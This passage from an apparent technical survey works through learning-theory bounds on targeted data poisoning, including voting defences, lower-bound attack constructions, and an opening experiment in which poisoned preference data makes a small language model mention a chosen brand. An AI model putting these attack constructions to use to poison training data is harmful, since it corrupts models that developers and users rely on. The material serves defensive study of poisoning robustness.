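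For language models, voting has so far worked better against real attacks than its certificates would suggest. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a vote among 20 copies of a small language model, OLMo-1B, each trained on a different part of a dataset of human preferences. The copies vote on every word fragment of the answer. An attacker poisoned 10% of the data to make the model bring up a chosen subject. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% of the time against the vote. A vote among 20 models can certify at most ten changes, which is less than 10% of any dataset with more than 100 examples (own calculation). The experiment used an existing attack, and one designed to defeat the vote might do better.

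## What learning theory proves about attacks on a chosen input

The argument that voting is nearly optimal depends on the lethal dose conjecture, which is unproved. Learning theorists have proved limits of a similar form without assuming the conjecture, but only for the average test input and the worst distribution of examples.

### The model

There are two labels, and the learner knows a class of classifiers with VC dimension d. The attack has five steps:

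1. The attacker chooses a distribution of labelled examples.
2. Chance draws N training examples and one more example, the target, from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees all of them, including the target's label, and replaces up to ηN training examples.
4. The learner receives the poisoned set, without knowing the target, and returns a classifier.
5. The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels the target.

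The targeted error is the probability that the attacker wins. Some targets, such as inputs right next to the boundary between "yes" and "no", are always easy to attack, so a useful guarantee can only ensure that they are rare.

Hanneke and colleagues split the targeted error into the ordinary error on clean data and instability, which is the probability that an attacker can change the prediction for the target, whether or not that prediction was correct. The targeted error is at least as large as either part and at most as large as their sum. A defender therefore needs a learner that is both accurate and stable, but these goals conflict because a learner that responds to a few genuine examples will also respond to a few poisoned ones.

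### When the poisoned share shrinks

To show that learning still works when the poisoned share of the training data shrinks, Gao and colleagues use a learner that trains on a random subsample and ignores the rest. If b of the N training examples are poisoned, the subsample has √(N/b) examples, and the probability that it contains any poison is at most √(b/N).

Suppose the attacker poisons √N examples. With N = 1,000,000, the attacker poisons 1,000 examples, and the subsample of about 32 contains poison at most 3.2% of the time. With N = 100,000,000, the subsample has 100 examples and contains poison at most 1% of the time (own calculation). As N grows, the subsample gets larger and is more likely to be clean, so the targeted error goes to zero.

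This learner works only if the attacker can't see which examples it draws. Against an attacker who can, Gao and colleagues use a vote among √(bN) models trained on separate blocks. In the case with a hundred million examples, that makes 1,000,000 blocks of 100 examples each, and the attacker can affect at most 10,000 blocks, which is again 1% (own calculation). They assign examples to blocks with a hash function, as Levine and Feizi do, but they also number repeated copies of the same example so that the copies don't all land in one block.

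If the attacker controls a fixed share η of the data, neither learner keeps improving as N grows. At η = 0.1%, for example, the subsample stays at about 32 examples. The question is then how small the targeted error can be for a given η.

### A fixed share: the upper bound

In the realizable case, some classifier in the class makes no errors. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the smallest targeted error a learner can guarantee in this case is Θ(dη), provided that N is at least 1/η, so that the attacker can replace at least one example.

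Stable Partition and Vote is a version of partition and vote in which the defender chooses the number of blocks based on how much poison they expect. If they expect a share η of the N training examples to be poisoned, the learner divides the data into 7ηN blocks of 1/(7η) examples each. The blocks can be consecutive stretches of the training set, because replacing an example doesn't move the others.

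On each block, the learner runs the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. After training on b clean examples, its average error is at most d/(b + 1), where d is the VC dimension of the class. The algorithm considers every way the class can label the b training inputs and the test input together, and connects two labellings if they differ on exactly one input. It gives each connection a direction in advance. If the training labels leave the test label open, the two remaining labellings are connected, and the algorithm picks the one the connection points to. The directions can be chosen so that at most d connections lead away from any one labelling, including the true one. The algorithm is therefore wrong for at most d of the b + 1 possible choices of test input, all of which are equally likely.

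The bound on the targeted error now takes four steps:

- Each replacement affects one block, so the attacker can spoil at most ηN of the 7ηN blocks, or one in seven.
- The vote is wrong only if at least half of the blocks are wrong. Since the attacker can spoil only 14.3% of them, at least 35.7% must be wrong without his help.
- On average, the share of blocks that are wrong without his help is at most 7ηd, because each block has 1/(7η) examples.
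- By Markov's inequality, a share that averages 7ηd reaches 35.7% with probability at most 7ηd/0.357, which is 19.6ηd.

The published constant is 42 because Hanneke and colleagues allow for rounding and bound the chance that at least a third of the blocks are wrong. Using 4ηN blocks would lower the constant to 16. The attacker can then spoil at most a quarter of the blocks, so the majority vote fails only if at least another quarter are wrong without the attacker's help. Since the average error is 4ηd, the chance of that is at most 4ηd divided by 1/4, or 16ηd (own calculation).

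With η = 0.001, N = 1,000,000 and d = 1, the attacker replaces 1,000 examples. The learner trains one classifier on each of 7,000 blocks of about 143 examples, and each classifier misclassifies at most 0.7% of inputs on average. At most about 2% of targets can then be misclassified by 36% or more of these classifiers, so the targeted error is at most about 2%, or 4.2% with the published constant (own calculation).

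Markov's inequality allows for the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the same few inputs. In the threshold task, we can calculate the actual share of vulnerable inputs for blocks that use the halfway rule. An input is vulnerable if it lies within about 0.12 of the threshold on the scale from 0 to 100, as 0.24% of inputs do. No learner could do much better, because an attacker who relabels 1,000 examples can move the apparent threshold by 0.1 in either direction, past 0.2% of inputs in total (own calculation).

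A majority vote among classifiers from a class usually isn't in the class itself. For example, the majority vote of three straight-line classifiers may have a boundary with corners. If the defender needs a single flat boundary, Hanneke and colleagues guarantee a targeted error of at most 20d³η. For d = 3 and η = 0.01%, this is 5.4%, compared with 1.3% for the vote (own calculation). They don't know whether the extra factor of d² is necessary.

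### Accuracy given up for stability

Without poison, the one-inclusion algorithm trained on all 1,000,000 examples would have an error of at most one in a million. Stable Partition and Vote loses this accuracy, and Gao and colleagues prove in another theorem that some such loss is unavoidable.

One proof uses two parallel circles, one directly above the other, and classifiers that are planes through the point midway between them. Inputs are spread evenly over both circles, with "yes" on the upper one and "no" on the lower one. For a target on the upper circle, the attacker relabels a short arc around it and the opposite arc on the lower circle. A slightly tilted plane now fits the data perfectly. Any learner whose error goes to zero on every realizable distribution must eventually learn the tilted plane, because the poisoned set looks like clean data labeled by that plane. Since the attacker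 can do this for any target, the learner's targeted error approaches 100% as the number of training examples N grows, however small the fixed poisoned share η.

This is consistent with the Θ(dη) theorem, which gives an error of at most 126η for planes through a point in three dimensions (d = 3), because the error of Stable Partition and Vote doesn't go to zero. At η = 0.001, the two arcs contain about 0.07% of the inputs, so only about 9% of its 143-example blocks include any example from them. The blocks without such examples outvote the rest. If the tilted plane were the true one, the learner would keep getting the arcs wrong even with unlimited data (own argument). The defender has to decide in advance to ignore patterns found in less than a certain share of the data.

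Gao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They attacked nearest-neighbour, logistic regression and neural network models, and found that the more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that models which fit their training data closely are easier to mislead about a single input. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to limit such close fitting, did not reduce the vulnerability.

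### A fixed share: the lower bound

To show that no learner can beat order dη, Hanneke and colleagues take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input is common, and the other d − 1 are rare, with probability η/2 each. A coin flip decides each input's label, so knowing one label doesn't help the learner predict the others.

The training set contains ηN/2 copies of each rare input on average, so by Markov's inequality a given one has at most ηN copies at least half of the time. When it does, the attacker can relabel every copy. He can therefore produce the same two poisoned sets whatever the true label was, one with every copy labelled "yes" and one with every copy labelled "no". However the learner responds to these two sets, at least half of the time the attacker can choose one on which it is wrong with probability at least one half.

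The target is rare with probability η(d − 1)/2, it has few enough copies with probability at least 1/2, the attack works with probability at least 1/2, and the learner is then wrong with probability at least 1/2. Multiplying these gives a targeted error of at least η(d − 1)/16, which is at least ηd/32 when d is 2 or more.

For a large training set, the even split that Bshouty and colleagues use on a single input gives a stronger lower bound. If each rare input has a probability slightly below 2η, the attacker can split the target's labels evenly, and the targeted error is about η(d − 1) (own calculation). For η = 0.001 and d = 11, this is 1%, while the upper bound for the vote with 4ηN blocks is 17.6%. The published lower and upper bounds have constants of 1/32 and 42, so they differ by a factor of 1,344. Hanneke and colleagues list closing the gap as an open problem.

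The factor d comes from the attacker knowing the target. An attacker who can relabel ηN examples can spoil only one or two of the d − 1 rare inputs at a time, but one who knows which rare input will be tested can always choose that input.

### Noisy labels and deterministic learners

In the agnostic case, even the best classifier in the class may make errors, for example because the labels contain mistakes or because the inputs don't determine the answer. Theorists therefore measure the learner's excess error, which is its error minus OPT, the error of that best classifier.

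Hanneke and colleagues reduce the problem to coin tosses. Every example has the same input x, and its label is a toss that lands heads with unknown probability p. The learner sees N tosses, up to ηN of them changed by the attacker, and must predict one more. The attacker knows the result of that last toss. Without poison, the best strategy is to predict the more likely side, which is wrong with probability OPT = min(p, 1 − p).

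A deterministic learner always gives the same answer for the same data. The obvious one predicts whichever side came up more often in the training set. Suppose the coin is fair and N = 1,000,000. The number of heads averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. By changing 1,000 tosses, or 0.1% of the data, the attacker can make either side the majority in about 98% of training sets. He chooses the side opposite the target, so the learner is wrong about 98% of the time, although OPT is 50% (own calculation).

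The same thing happens to every deterministic learner. Assume it predicts heads when every toss is heads and tails when every toss is tails, since a learner that doesn't is easy to defeat without poison. As p, the coin's probability of heads, rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts heads rises continuously from 0 to 1, so for some coin it is exactly 50%. For that coin, a theorem by Michel Talagrand shows that changing at most about √(N ln 2N) of the N tosses can reverse the prediction for nearly every sequence. For a million tosses, that is about 3,800 changes, or 0.4% (own calculation). This share shrinks as N grows, so more data makes a deterministic learner easier to attack.

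With a larger budget, the attacker can also start from a more predictable coin. If it lands heads 40% of the time, he can change a tenth of the tosses to make it look fair, then push the learner's prediction whichever way he wants. The learner is wrong nearly every time, while OPT is 40%. So no deterministic learner can guarantee a targeted error below 2·OPT, even if the guarantee allows a small added term.

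Deterministic learners can still be useful when the labels are nearly clean. Stable Partition and Vote, with a version of the one-inclusion algorithm that handles noisy labels, guarantees a targeted error of at most C·OPT plus a term of order dη, for some constant C. If OPT is 0.1%, the C·OPT term is only 1% even when C is 10. The smallest possible value of C is unknown, but it is at least 2.

### The poisoned coin

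Hanneke and colleagues left open whether learners that make random choices could do better. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren, Moran and Waknine proved that they can. The lowest excess error a learner can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

For a single coin, it is enough to predict the side that came up more often in a random subsample of about 1/η tosses. With a million tosses and η = 0.001, the subsample has 1,000 tosses, of which one is poisoned on average. The number of heads in the subsample varies by about 16 from draw to draw, so one toss rarely decides the majority. For a fair coin, the attack raises this learner's error only from 50% to about 52.5%, whereas the same 1,000 changes to the million tosses made the majority of the full sample wrong 98% of the time (own calculation).

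A larger subsample increases the error that poison can add but reduces the error from random variation. With k tosses, poison adds at most about 0.8·η√k to the error, and random variation in a clean subsample adds at most about 0.17/√k. Both terms are of order √η when k is about 1/η. At η = 0.001 and k = 1,000, they add up to about three percentage points (own calculation, treating the counts as normally distributed).

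Chornomaz and colleagues show that no learner can do better than order √η by looking at how a learner's predictions change with p. At p = ½ + √η, or 53.2% in the example, predicting tails is wrong 53.2% of the time and predicting heads only 46.8%. A learner with a low excess error must therefore nearly always predict heads when p is 53.2%, and nearly always tails when p is 46.8%. The range between these values divides into about 32 steps of 0.2 percentage points. The probability of predicting heads rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over these steps, so on at least one of them it rises by about 1/32, or 3.2 percentage points.

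The attacker picks the coin in the middle of that step. If the target is heads, he changes 0.1% of the tosses to tails, so that the data look as if they came from the lower end of the step. If the target is tails, he does the reverse. The learner's prediction then slightly favors the wrong side, and its error rises by about half of 3.2 points, or 1.6 points (own calculation). Any learner has to shift from predicting tails to predicting heads, however gradually.

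For larger d, the class can label d inputs independently, and each input behaves like a separate coin with N/d tosses. An attacker who knows the target can use all ηN changes on its coin, which alters a share dη of that coin's tosses. Replacing η with dη in the bound for one coin gives √(dη). If the attacker chose the coins' biases according to a pattern, a learner might infer one bias from the others. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore draw each bias independently from a fixed distribution that is hard for every learner.

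In this lower bound, the attacker doesn't need to see the training set, only to know the distribution and the target and to shift the distribution slightly before the sample is drawn. This makes the result more relevant to someone who plants poisoned pages on the web. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), Blanc and Valiant prove more generally that if a method works against an attacker who can't see the sample, it can be made to work about as well against one who can. To do this, the defender collects polynomially more data and runs the method on a random subsample.

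More data doesn't remove the limit either. Lower bounds in learning theory usually allow a different hard distribution for each sample size, so they don't rule out that the error on any one distribution eventually falls. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

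### From coins to general classes

Training an ordinary learner on a small subsample doesn't achieve √(dη) for every class. The method works for the coin because an attacker usually has to alter about √k of k tosses to change the majority. For general classes, Chornomaz and colleagues point out that no natural learning rule is known to be as resilient. One well-chosen change to a small subsample might make a standard learner return a very different classifier, and a subsample of 1/η examples contains one poisoned example on average.

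Their learner therefore uses nearly all the data but chooses its classifier at random, favouring those that make few errors. For a finite class with m classifiers, it picks classifier h with probability proportional to

exp(−t · L(h)), where t = √(ln m / η)

and L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Researchers in data privacy use the same rule, called the exponential mechanism, to keep any one person's record from having much effect on a published result. Here it limits the effect of the attacker's examples.

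An attacker who replaces a share η of the data can change each L(h) by at most η. This changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(tη), and each probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη), because the sum of the weights changes too. With m = 1,000 and η = 0.0001, t is about 263, and the attacker can raise or lower any classifier's probability by only about 5%. But the learner sometimes picks a classifier that isn't the best. A classifier whose error is one percentage point higher than the best one's still gets about 7% of the best one's weight. On average, this adds at most (ln m)/t, or 2.6 percentage points, to the error on the training set (own calculations). A larger t would favour the best classifier more strongly but also give the attacker more influence.

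Infinite classes need one more step, because ln m would be infinite. The learner first draws about ½√(d/η) examples from one half of the data and keeps one classifier for each way the class can label them. It then uses the other half to apply the exponential rule to these classifiers. For d = 10 and η = 0.00001, the first step uses 500 examples. The chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%, even if the attacker puts all the poison in the half they are drawn from. But a class of VC dimension 10 may be able to label 500 inputs in about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways (own calculations). The theorem does not account for computing time, and listing that many classifiers would be impossible in practice.

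The constants are also too large for the bounds to help in choosing how much poison to plan for. The proved upper bound is 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), which falls below 50% only when dη is less than about one in a million (own calculation). The lower bound is √(dη)/36. Together, the bounds do establish how the error grows with d and η.

### Random bits that the attacker can see

A learner that makes random choices becomes deterministic once those choices are fixed, so we might expect an attacker who sees the random bits before poisoning the data to defeat it as easily as any deterministic learner. This is true for the simple subsampling rule. An attacker who knows which 1,000 tosses the learner will draw can use all 1,000 changes on them and decide the majority every time (own argument).

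Chornomaz and colleagues show how to rebuild any randomised learner so that seeing its random bits doesn't help an attacker. For each possible training set, the original learner has some probability of answering "heads" for x. The new learner draws a single number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and answers "heads" if r is at most that probability. Each answer is as likely as before, but for a given r, changing the training set changes the answer only if r lies between the old and new probabilities.

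Suppose an attacker can change the training set to move the learner's probability of answering "heads" anywhere between 47.5% and 52.5%, and the correct answer is heads. An attacker who can't see r lowers the probability to 47.5%, so the learner is wrong 52.5% of the time. An attacker who sees r can make the learner wrong only if r is above 0.475, because no change within the attacker's budget lowers the probability below 47.5%. This also happens 52.5% of the time (own example).

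The attack on deterministic learners no longer works because the attacker must choose the coin before the learner draws r. Once r is fixed, the new learner still has a tipping point, where small changes to the data reverse its answer, but the attacker can't choose a coin that lies at that point without knowing r. If he could choose the coin after seeing r, the defence would fail.

### The two theorems in terms of n

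Classical learning theory gives the number of clean examples needed for an average error of ε. It is of order d/ε in the realizable case, and of order d/ε² for an excess error of ε in the agnostic case. Setting the targeted error equal to ε in each theorem gives the tolerable share of poison (own calculation, with constants set to one and logarithms ignored):

| | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
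| Clean examples needed, n | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Targeted error at poisoned share η | dη | √(dη) |
| Share η at which this equals ε | ε/d = 1/n | ε²/d = 1/n |
| n for d = 10 and ε = 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Poisoned examples tolerated out of 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

In both cases, the tolerable share is 1/n, the same as in the lethal dose conjecture. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) comes close to stating the realizable half directly. In it, Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao study attackers who can only add correctly labelled examples. They prove that for some classes, a learner needs on the order of t·d/ε training examples to withstand t poisoned ones. This is t times the number n needed without an attack, so a training set of N examples withstands only about N/n poisoned ones. They also note that, in the worst case, requiring the poison to be correctly labelled doesn't make learning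 fundamentally easier.

The agreement with N/n is more meaningful in the realizable case. The hard distribution there consists of rare inputs whose labels the learner must memorise, much as in the memorisation task, so the agreement holds for each rare input as well as on average (own argument).

In the agnostic case, the theorem concerns a small rise in average error, not a successful attack on one input. In the coin example with η = 0.001, the attacker raised the subsampling learner's error from 50% to 52.5% by choosing a coin on which the learner was already undecided. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time and the learner has a million tosses, the attacker would have to change about 5% of them to make tails as common as heads (own calculation). The √(dη) bound therefore doesn't determine the lethal dose for such an input.

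### Worst distributions and ordinary ones

Both lower bounds hold for every class of VC dimension d (apart from trivial ones in the realizable case), but only for a distribution chosen to be hard. A class may tolerate far more poison on other distributions, because the theorems limit only guarantees that hold for every distribution. Such guarantees must cover the distribution with d − 1 rare inputs, even if no real dataset looks like it.

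Gao and colleagues give the example of classifiers that divide a sphere in d dimensions with a flat boundary through its centre, a class of VC dimension d. If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, a learner can succeed as long as the poisoned share is small compared with 1/√d. The worst-case theorem guarantees success only when the share is small compared with 1/d. For d = 10,000, the two thresholds are 1% and 0.01% (own calculation, with constants set to one).

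The difference comes from geometry. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical point on a sphere of radius 1 lies about 0.01 from the true boundary. To get it mislabeled, the attacker has to make the boundary appear tilted by about 0.01 radians. About 0.3% of the sphere lies between the old and new boundaries, and the attacker has to relabel all the training examples there, or about 3,000 out of a million (own calculation). This distribution has no rare inputs whose labels depend on only a handful of examples, so the attacker can't mislead the learner about a typical target by corrupting just a few.

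## Tasks that tolerate more poison than the conjecture allows

In the sphere example, learners tolerate more poison than the worst-case theorem guarantees. The lethal dose conjecture is stronger than that theorem, because it implies that on every task and every input, an attacker can defeat any plausible learner with at most a fixed multiple of N/n changes. Several simple tasks are counterexamples. In each, a plausible learner tolerates many times N/n changes, and the factor grows without limit as the task varies, so no single constant C works for all of them (own argument).

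### An input with a noisy label

Suppose that every training example has the same input x₀, labelled 1 with probability 51% and 0 with probability 49% (own calculations throughout this subsection). Wang and colleagues' formal statement allows such noise because it defines the right answer as the most likely label. As in the memorisation task, a plausible learner must swap its predictions when we swap the two labels.

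On clean data, no plausible learner does better than one that predicts the more common label. With n examples, that prediction is correct with probability Φ(0.02√n), which reaches 90% at n ≈ 4,100. For a training set of N = 1,000,000 examples, N/n is therefore about 244.

A learner can take the majority label over the whole training set, which has about 510,000 examples labelled 1 and 490,000 labelled 0. Each relabelling reduces the lead of 20,000 by two, so the attacker must relabel about 10,000 examples to erase it. Each relabelling counts as one removal and one insertion, so the attack takes about 20,000 changes, or 82 times N/n. Chance has little effect on this figure, because the lead's standard deviation is only 1,000.

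The conjecture's budget is an average over training sets, and the attacker only needs the learner to be wrong half the time, so he can leave alone the half of the training sets with the largest leads. He still makes about 9,600 changes on average, which is 39 times N/n.

No plausible learner can tolerate much more poison than this. If the attacker relabels each 1 with probability 1/51, he changes 10,000 labels on average and the data look like tosses of a fair coin. A plausible learner must then give both labels equal probability.

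The discrepancy grows as the label gets noisier:

| Probability of label 1 | n | N/n for N = 1,000,000 | Relabellings needed | Insertions and removals, as a multiple of N/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 40 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 8 |
| 51% | 4,100 | 244 | 10,000 | 82 |
| 50.1% | 411,000 | 2.4 | 1,000 | 820 |

If β is the distance from 50%, a learner needs on the order of 1/β² clean examples, because a smaller sample often gives the wrong majority by chance. In a much larger training set of N examples, chance has little effect, and the attacker has to relabel βN examples to overturn the majority. Under the conjecture, the learner could tolerate only on the order of β²N poisoned examples.

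Partition and vote also exceeds N/n here if each block holds a single example. With blocks of 4,100 examples, it certifies only about 98 changes. With one example per block, the vote is the majority over the whole training set, and it certifies half the lead, or 10,000 changes. The defender has to number repeated copies, as Gao and colleagues do, because the hash would otherwise put them all in the same block. So voting is still close to optimal in this task, although N/n is not the limit.

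### One bias or every bias

This result is compatible with the theorem on the poisoned coin in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, where the tolerable share of poison did match 1/n. In that theorem, the attacker picks a nearly fair coin that is hard for the given learner, whereas the conjecture fixes the coin before the learner is chosen.

Suppose the attacker can relabel 0.5% of a million tosses. That is too few to overturn the majority on the 51% coin but enough on a fair coin, where a learner that follows the majority would be wrong nearly every time. Following the majority of a random subsample of 200 tosses avoids this failure, but on the 51% coin it gives the more likely answer only 61% of the time on clean data and 56% of the time under attack (own calculations).

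A defender who needs a guarantee for every coin would choose the subsample, but the full majority is better for an input known to have a clear majority label. The defender doesn't need to know that the majority is 51%, because a 0.5% attack can change the full majority's result only on coins within about half a percentage point of fair, plus a small margin for chance.

### Medians for nearly tied classes

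The bell-shaped classes, for which the bounds in Wang and colleagues' two lemmas did not match, give a second counterexample. The calculations in this subsection are this report's own. With centres at −1 and 1.01 and x₀ at 0, n is about 65,700. For a million training examples, N/n is therefore about 15, but the known attack replaces about 1,995 of them. An attack with fewer replacements might have saved the conjecture.

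A learner that predicts the class whose median input is closer to x₀ rules this out. It is plausible because it treats the classes alike and favours the closer centre at every sample size.

Each class has about 500,000 examples, and about 1,995 of them lie in any interval of length 0.01 near its centre. To shift a median by 0.01, the attacker must therefore move about 1,995 examples from one side of it to the other. Splitting the changes between the two classes doesn't reduce the total. The median learner therefore tolerates about 1,995 replacements, give or take 500 for chance, the same number the known attack needs. Counted as insertions and removals, this is about 262 times N/n, and it would be about 2,600 times N/n if the gap were ten times smaller.

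In this task, the learner that needs the fewest clean examples is among the least robust. It compares the averages of the two classes instead of their medians, and a single poisoned example about 5,000 units from its class can defeat it by shifting an average of 500,000 numbers by 0.01. The median learner needs about 1.57 times as many clean examples, or 103,000, for the same accuracy.

Voting among models trained on separate blocks of examples can protect the averages. Using blocks of n examples certifies only six changes, but using consecutive blocks of two certifies about 600 replacements, just under a third of what the median learner tolerates. Each two-example model is right only slightly more than half the time, but having 500,000 of them makes up for this.

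### Parities

In both tasks so far, the data are noisy. The next task has no noise. Each input is a string of d = 100 random bits, and the true rule is a parity. A parity picks out certain positions, for example 3, 17 and 58, and labels a string 1 if it has an odd number of 1s there. The learner knows that the rule is a parity but not which positions it uses. (The calculations in this subsection are also our own.)

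A plausible learner is not allowed to favour one parity over another, so it has to guess when the parities that fit the data disagree about x₀. On clean data, every example is a linear equation in 100 unknowns, one for whether each position is included in the parity. About n = 102 examples are enough to label a typical input correctly 90% of the time. With N = 100,000 training examples, N/n is about 980.

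If the defender cuts the data into consecutive blocks of 110 examples, nearly all of the 909 models find the true parity, and the vote certifies about 450 replacements. Smaller blocks don't help, because a model with only 90 examples can work out the label of about one input in a thousand and has to guess the rest.

The learner could instead search all 2¹⁰⁰ parities for the one that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Any two parities give different labels to exactly half of all strings. On 100,000 random strings, the true parity therefore differs from a typical wrong one on about 50,000, and from the closest wrong one on about 48,000. The attacker has to relabel half of those 48,000 before the closest wrong parity fits equally well, so this learner tolerates about 24,000 replacements, about 50 times as many as the vote certifies.

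A theorem by Balcan and colleagues explains why this is close to the limit. For noise-free labels, a learner can guarantee the correct label of an input against an η share of poison exactly when every classifier in the class that differs from the true one on at most a 2η share of examples gives that input the same label. Every other parity differs from the true one on about half of the examples, so the learner can guarantee the labels of nearly all inputs until η approaches one quarter. Beyond that, the attacker can relabel half of the examples on which the true parity and another parity differ, and the learner can no longer tell which of the two is true.

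n grows with d, but the attacker still has to change almost a quarter of the data, provided that N is large compared with d. The tolerable amount of poison therefore exceeds N/n by a factor proportional to d. The certificate from voting shrinks with N/d, so voting falls short of the optimum in this task by more than a constant factor.

### Parities and computing time

The learner that searches all parities is impractical, because checking 2¹⁰⁰ parities at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. If the data are clean, a computer can find the right parity almost instantly by solving 100 linear equations. But a few wrong labels make the equations contradict one another, and the usual method of solving them spreads each error to other equations.

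Learning parity with noise is the problem of finding the parity when a fixed share of labels is wrong. Even when the errors are random, the best known methods take time that grows almost exponentially with the number of bits. Cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that no fast method exists.

When poison is scarce, a simpler method works. The learner repeatedly draws 110 examples at random, solves the equations and checks the resulting parity against all 100,000 examples. If the attacker has replaced 5,000 of the 100,000, about one draw in 280 contains no poison. The parity from a clean draw nearly always fits at least 95,000 examples, while no wrong parity fits more than about 57,000, so a few hundred draws are usually enough to find the true one. Kearns and Li's conversion uses the same idea, but elsewhere it protects only average accuracy. Here it also protects individual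 inputs, because a parity with low overall error must be exactly the right one (own argument).

This fast learner tolerates about five times N/n replacements and eleven times as many as the vote certifies. It can't tolerate much more than that when d is large. With 24% poison, a draw of 100 examples is clean about once in 10¹² tries, and a large computer could still make that many. For 1,000 bits at the same share, a draw of 1,000 examples is clean about once in 10¹¹⁹ tries. If the number of draws grows only polynomially in n, the method tolerates a poisoned share of order (log n)/n. If learning parity with noise is hard, fast learners can't tolerate a fixed poisoned share on this task. A conjecture restricted to fast learners would then be much more accurate here, but it would still need at least a logarithmic factor (own calculations and argument).

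### Flat boundaries

Even when restricted to fast learners, the conjecture fails for linear separators, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. Research on linear separators often assumes that the inputs follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, meaning that they have mean zero and unit variance in every direction, and that the logarithm of their density is a concave function. Log-concave distributions include bell-shaped Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes.

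*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives the main result for untargeted attacks on such data. Its algorithm improves a boundary in stages, each time concentrating on inputs in a narrow band around the current boundary and giving less weight to outliers there. As Balcan and colleagues restate the result, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and keeps the overall error below C₀η, for some constant C₀, when the attacker controls a random η share of the data. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d, although clean learning takes more examples as d grows.

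Balcan and colleagues extend the algorithm to targeted attacks in three steps:

- The boundary that the algorithm finds has an error of at most C₀η, so the true boundary is tilted from it by an angle of at most C₁η, for another constant C₁.
- A typical input has a length of about √d, so such a tilt can change the labels only of inputs within about C₁η√d of the boundary found. The learner guarantees labels only outside this band.
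- The density in any one direction is at most 1, so the band contains at most on the order of η√d of the inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, which holds even for learners with unlimited computing time. They work out a numerical example for inputs spread evenly over a ball, using a learner that need not be fast. In nine dimensions, with 1% of the training data poisoned and a large enough training set, this learner can guarantee the labels of more than 80% of inputs.

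To compare these rates with N/n, suppose that d = 100, N = 1,000,000 and the defender accepts errors on 1% of inputs (own calculations, with constants set to one and logarithms ignored):

| Quantity | Share of the data | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| N/n, with n = d/ε = 10,000 | ε/d = 0.01% | 100 |
| Tolerable poison, targeted attack | ε/√d = 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Tolerable poison, untargeted attack | ε = 1% | 10,000 |

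In these results, the attacker controls a random selection of the examples, so he can't choose which genuine examples to remove. Hanneke and colleagues note that later work extended the untargeted result to attackers who can make that choice.

A simple vote on a single input withstands targeted attackers who can choose any examples. Take the earlier example of inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 10,000 dimensions, with x₀ about 0.01 from the true boundary. Each training example votes for its own label if its direction is within 90 degrees of x₀'s, and for the opposite label otherwise. About 50.3% of the votes are right, so with a million examples the right label leads by about 6,400 votes. The attacker must relabel about 3,200 examples to erase that lead (own calculation).

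An attacker can tilt the apparent boundary past x₀ with the same number of relabellings, so the vote is as robust as any plausible learner, apart from chance. It also takes only one pass over the data. A learner needs on the order of d clean examples to label a typical x₀, because far fewer would barely constrain the boundary in most directions. N/n is therefore only about 100, and the vote tolerates more poison than that by a factor that grows with √d (own argument).

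### A limit that holds for every learner

N/n is not a general upper limit, but *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives one that depends on how often a learner fails on clean data. It uses concentration of measure, which means that in a long list of independent random draws, any set of outcomes that isn't extremely unlikely is only a few changes away from almost every outcome.

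Suppose a deterministic learner trained on N clean examples gets x₀ wrong with probability p. For a training set D, let h(D) be the smallest number of replacements that produces a set on which the learner is wrong. Replacing one example changes h by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality therefore says that h falls below its average A by a or more with probability at most e^(−2a²/N). If we set a = A, the event is that h is zero, which means that the learner is already wrong. This happens with probability p, so p ≤ e^(−2A²/N), or

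A ≤ √(N · ln(1/p) / 2).

An attacker who always makes the fewest replacements needed to fool the learner therefore succeeds every time, with at most this many replacements on average. For N = 1,000,000 and p = 1%, the limit is about 1,500 (own calculation).

When the true labels contain no noise, all the replacements can carry correct labels, because the attacker is moving to another training set that might have occurred naturally. The attacker must see the whole training set first. Mahloujifar and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks, in which the attacker decides about each example before seeing the later ones and raises the error only by an amount on the order of the share of data tampered with. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, study how to find concentration-based attacks in polynomial time.

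A similar argument works for learners that make random choices if p is the probability of drawing a training set on which the learner is wrong at least half the time. The attacker can then lower the probability of a correct answer to one half or less.

We checked the limit against the tasks above with our own calculations. For the 51% coin, the lead of 20,000 is 20 standard deviations, so the majority over a million examples has about an e^(−204) chance of being wrong. The formula gives about 10,100 replacements, while counting votes gives 10,000. For the median learner, p is about 0.003%, and the formula gives about 2,270 replacements, compared with 1,995.

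For parities, the formula is less precise. A clean set of 100,000 examples almost never leaves the label of x₀ undetermined, so p is about e^(−69,000) and the limit is about 59,000 replacements. Relabelling 24,000 examples is enough, but an attacker who must use correct labels needs about 48,000, because he has to replace every example on which the true parity disagrees with a rival parity that gives x₀ the other label.

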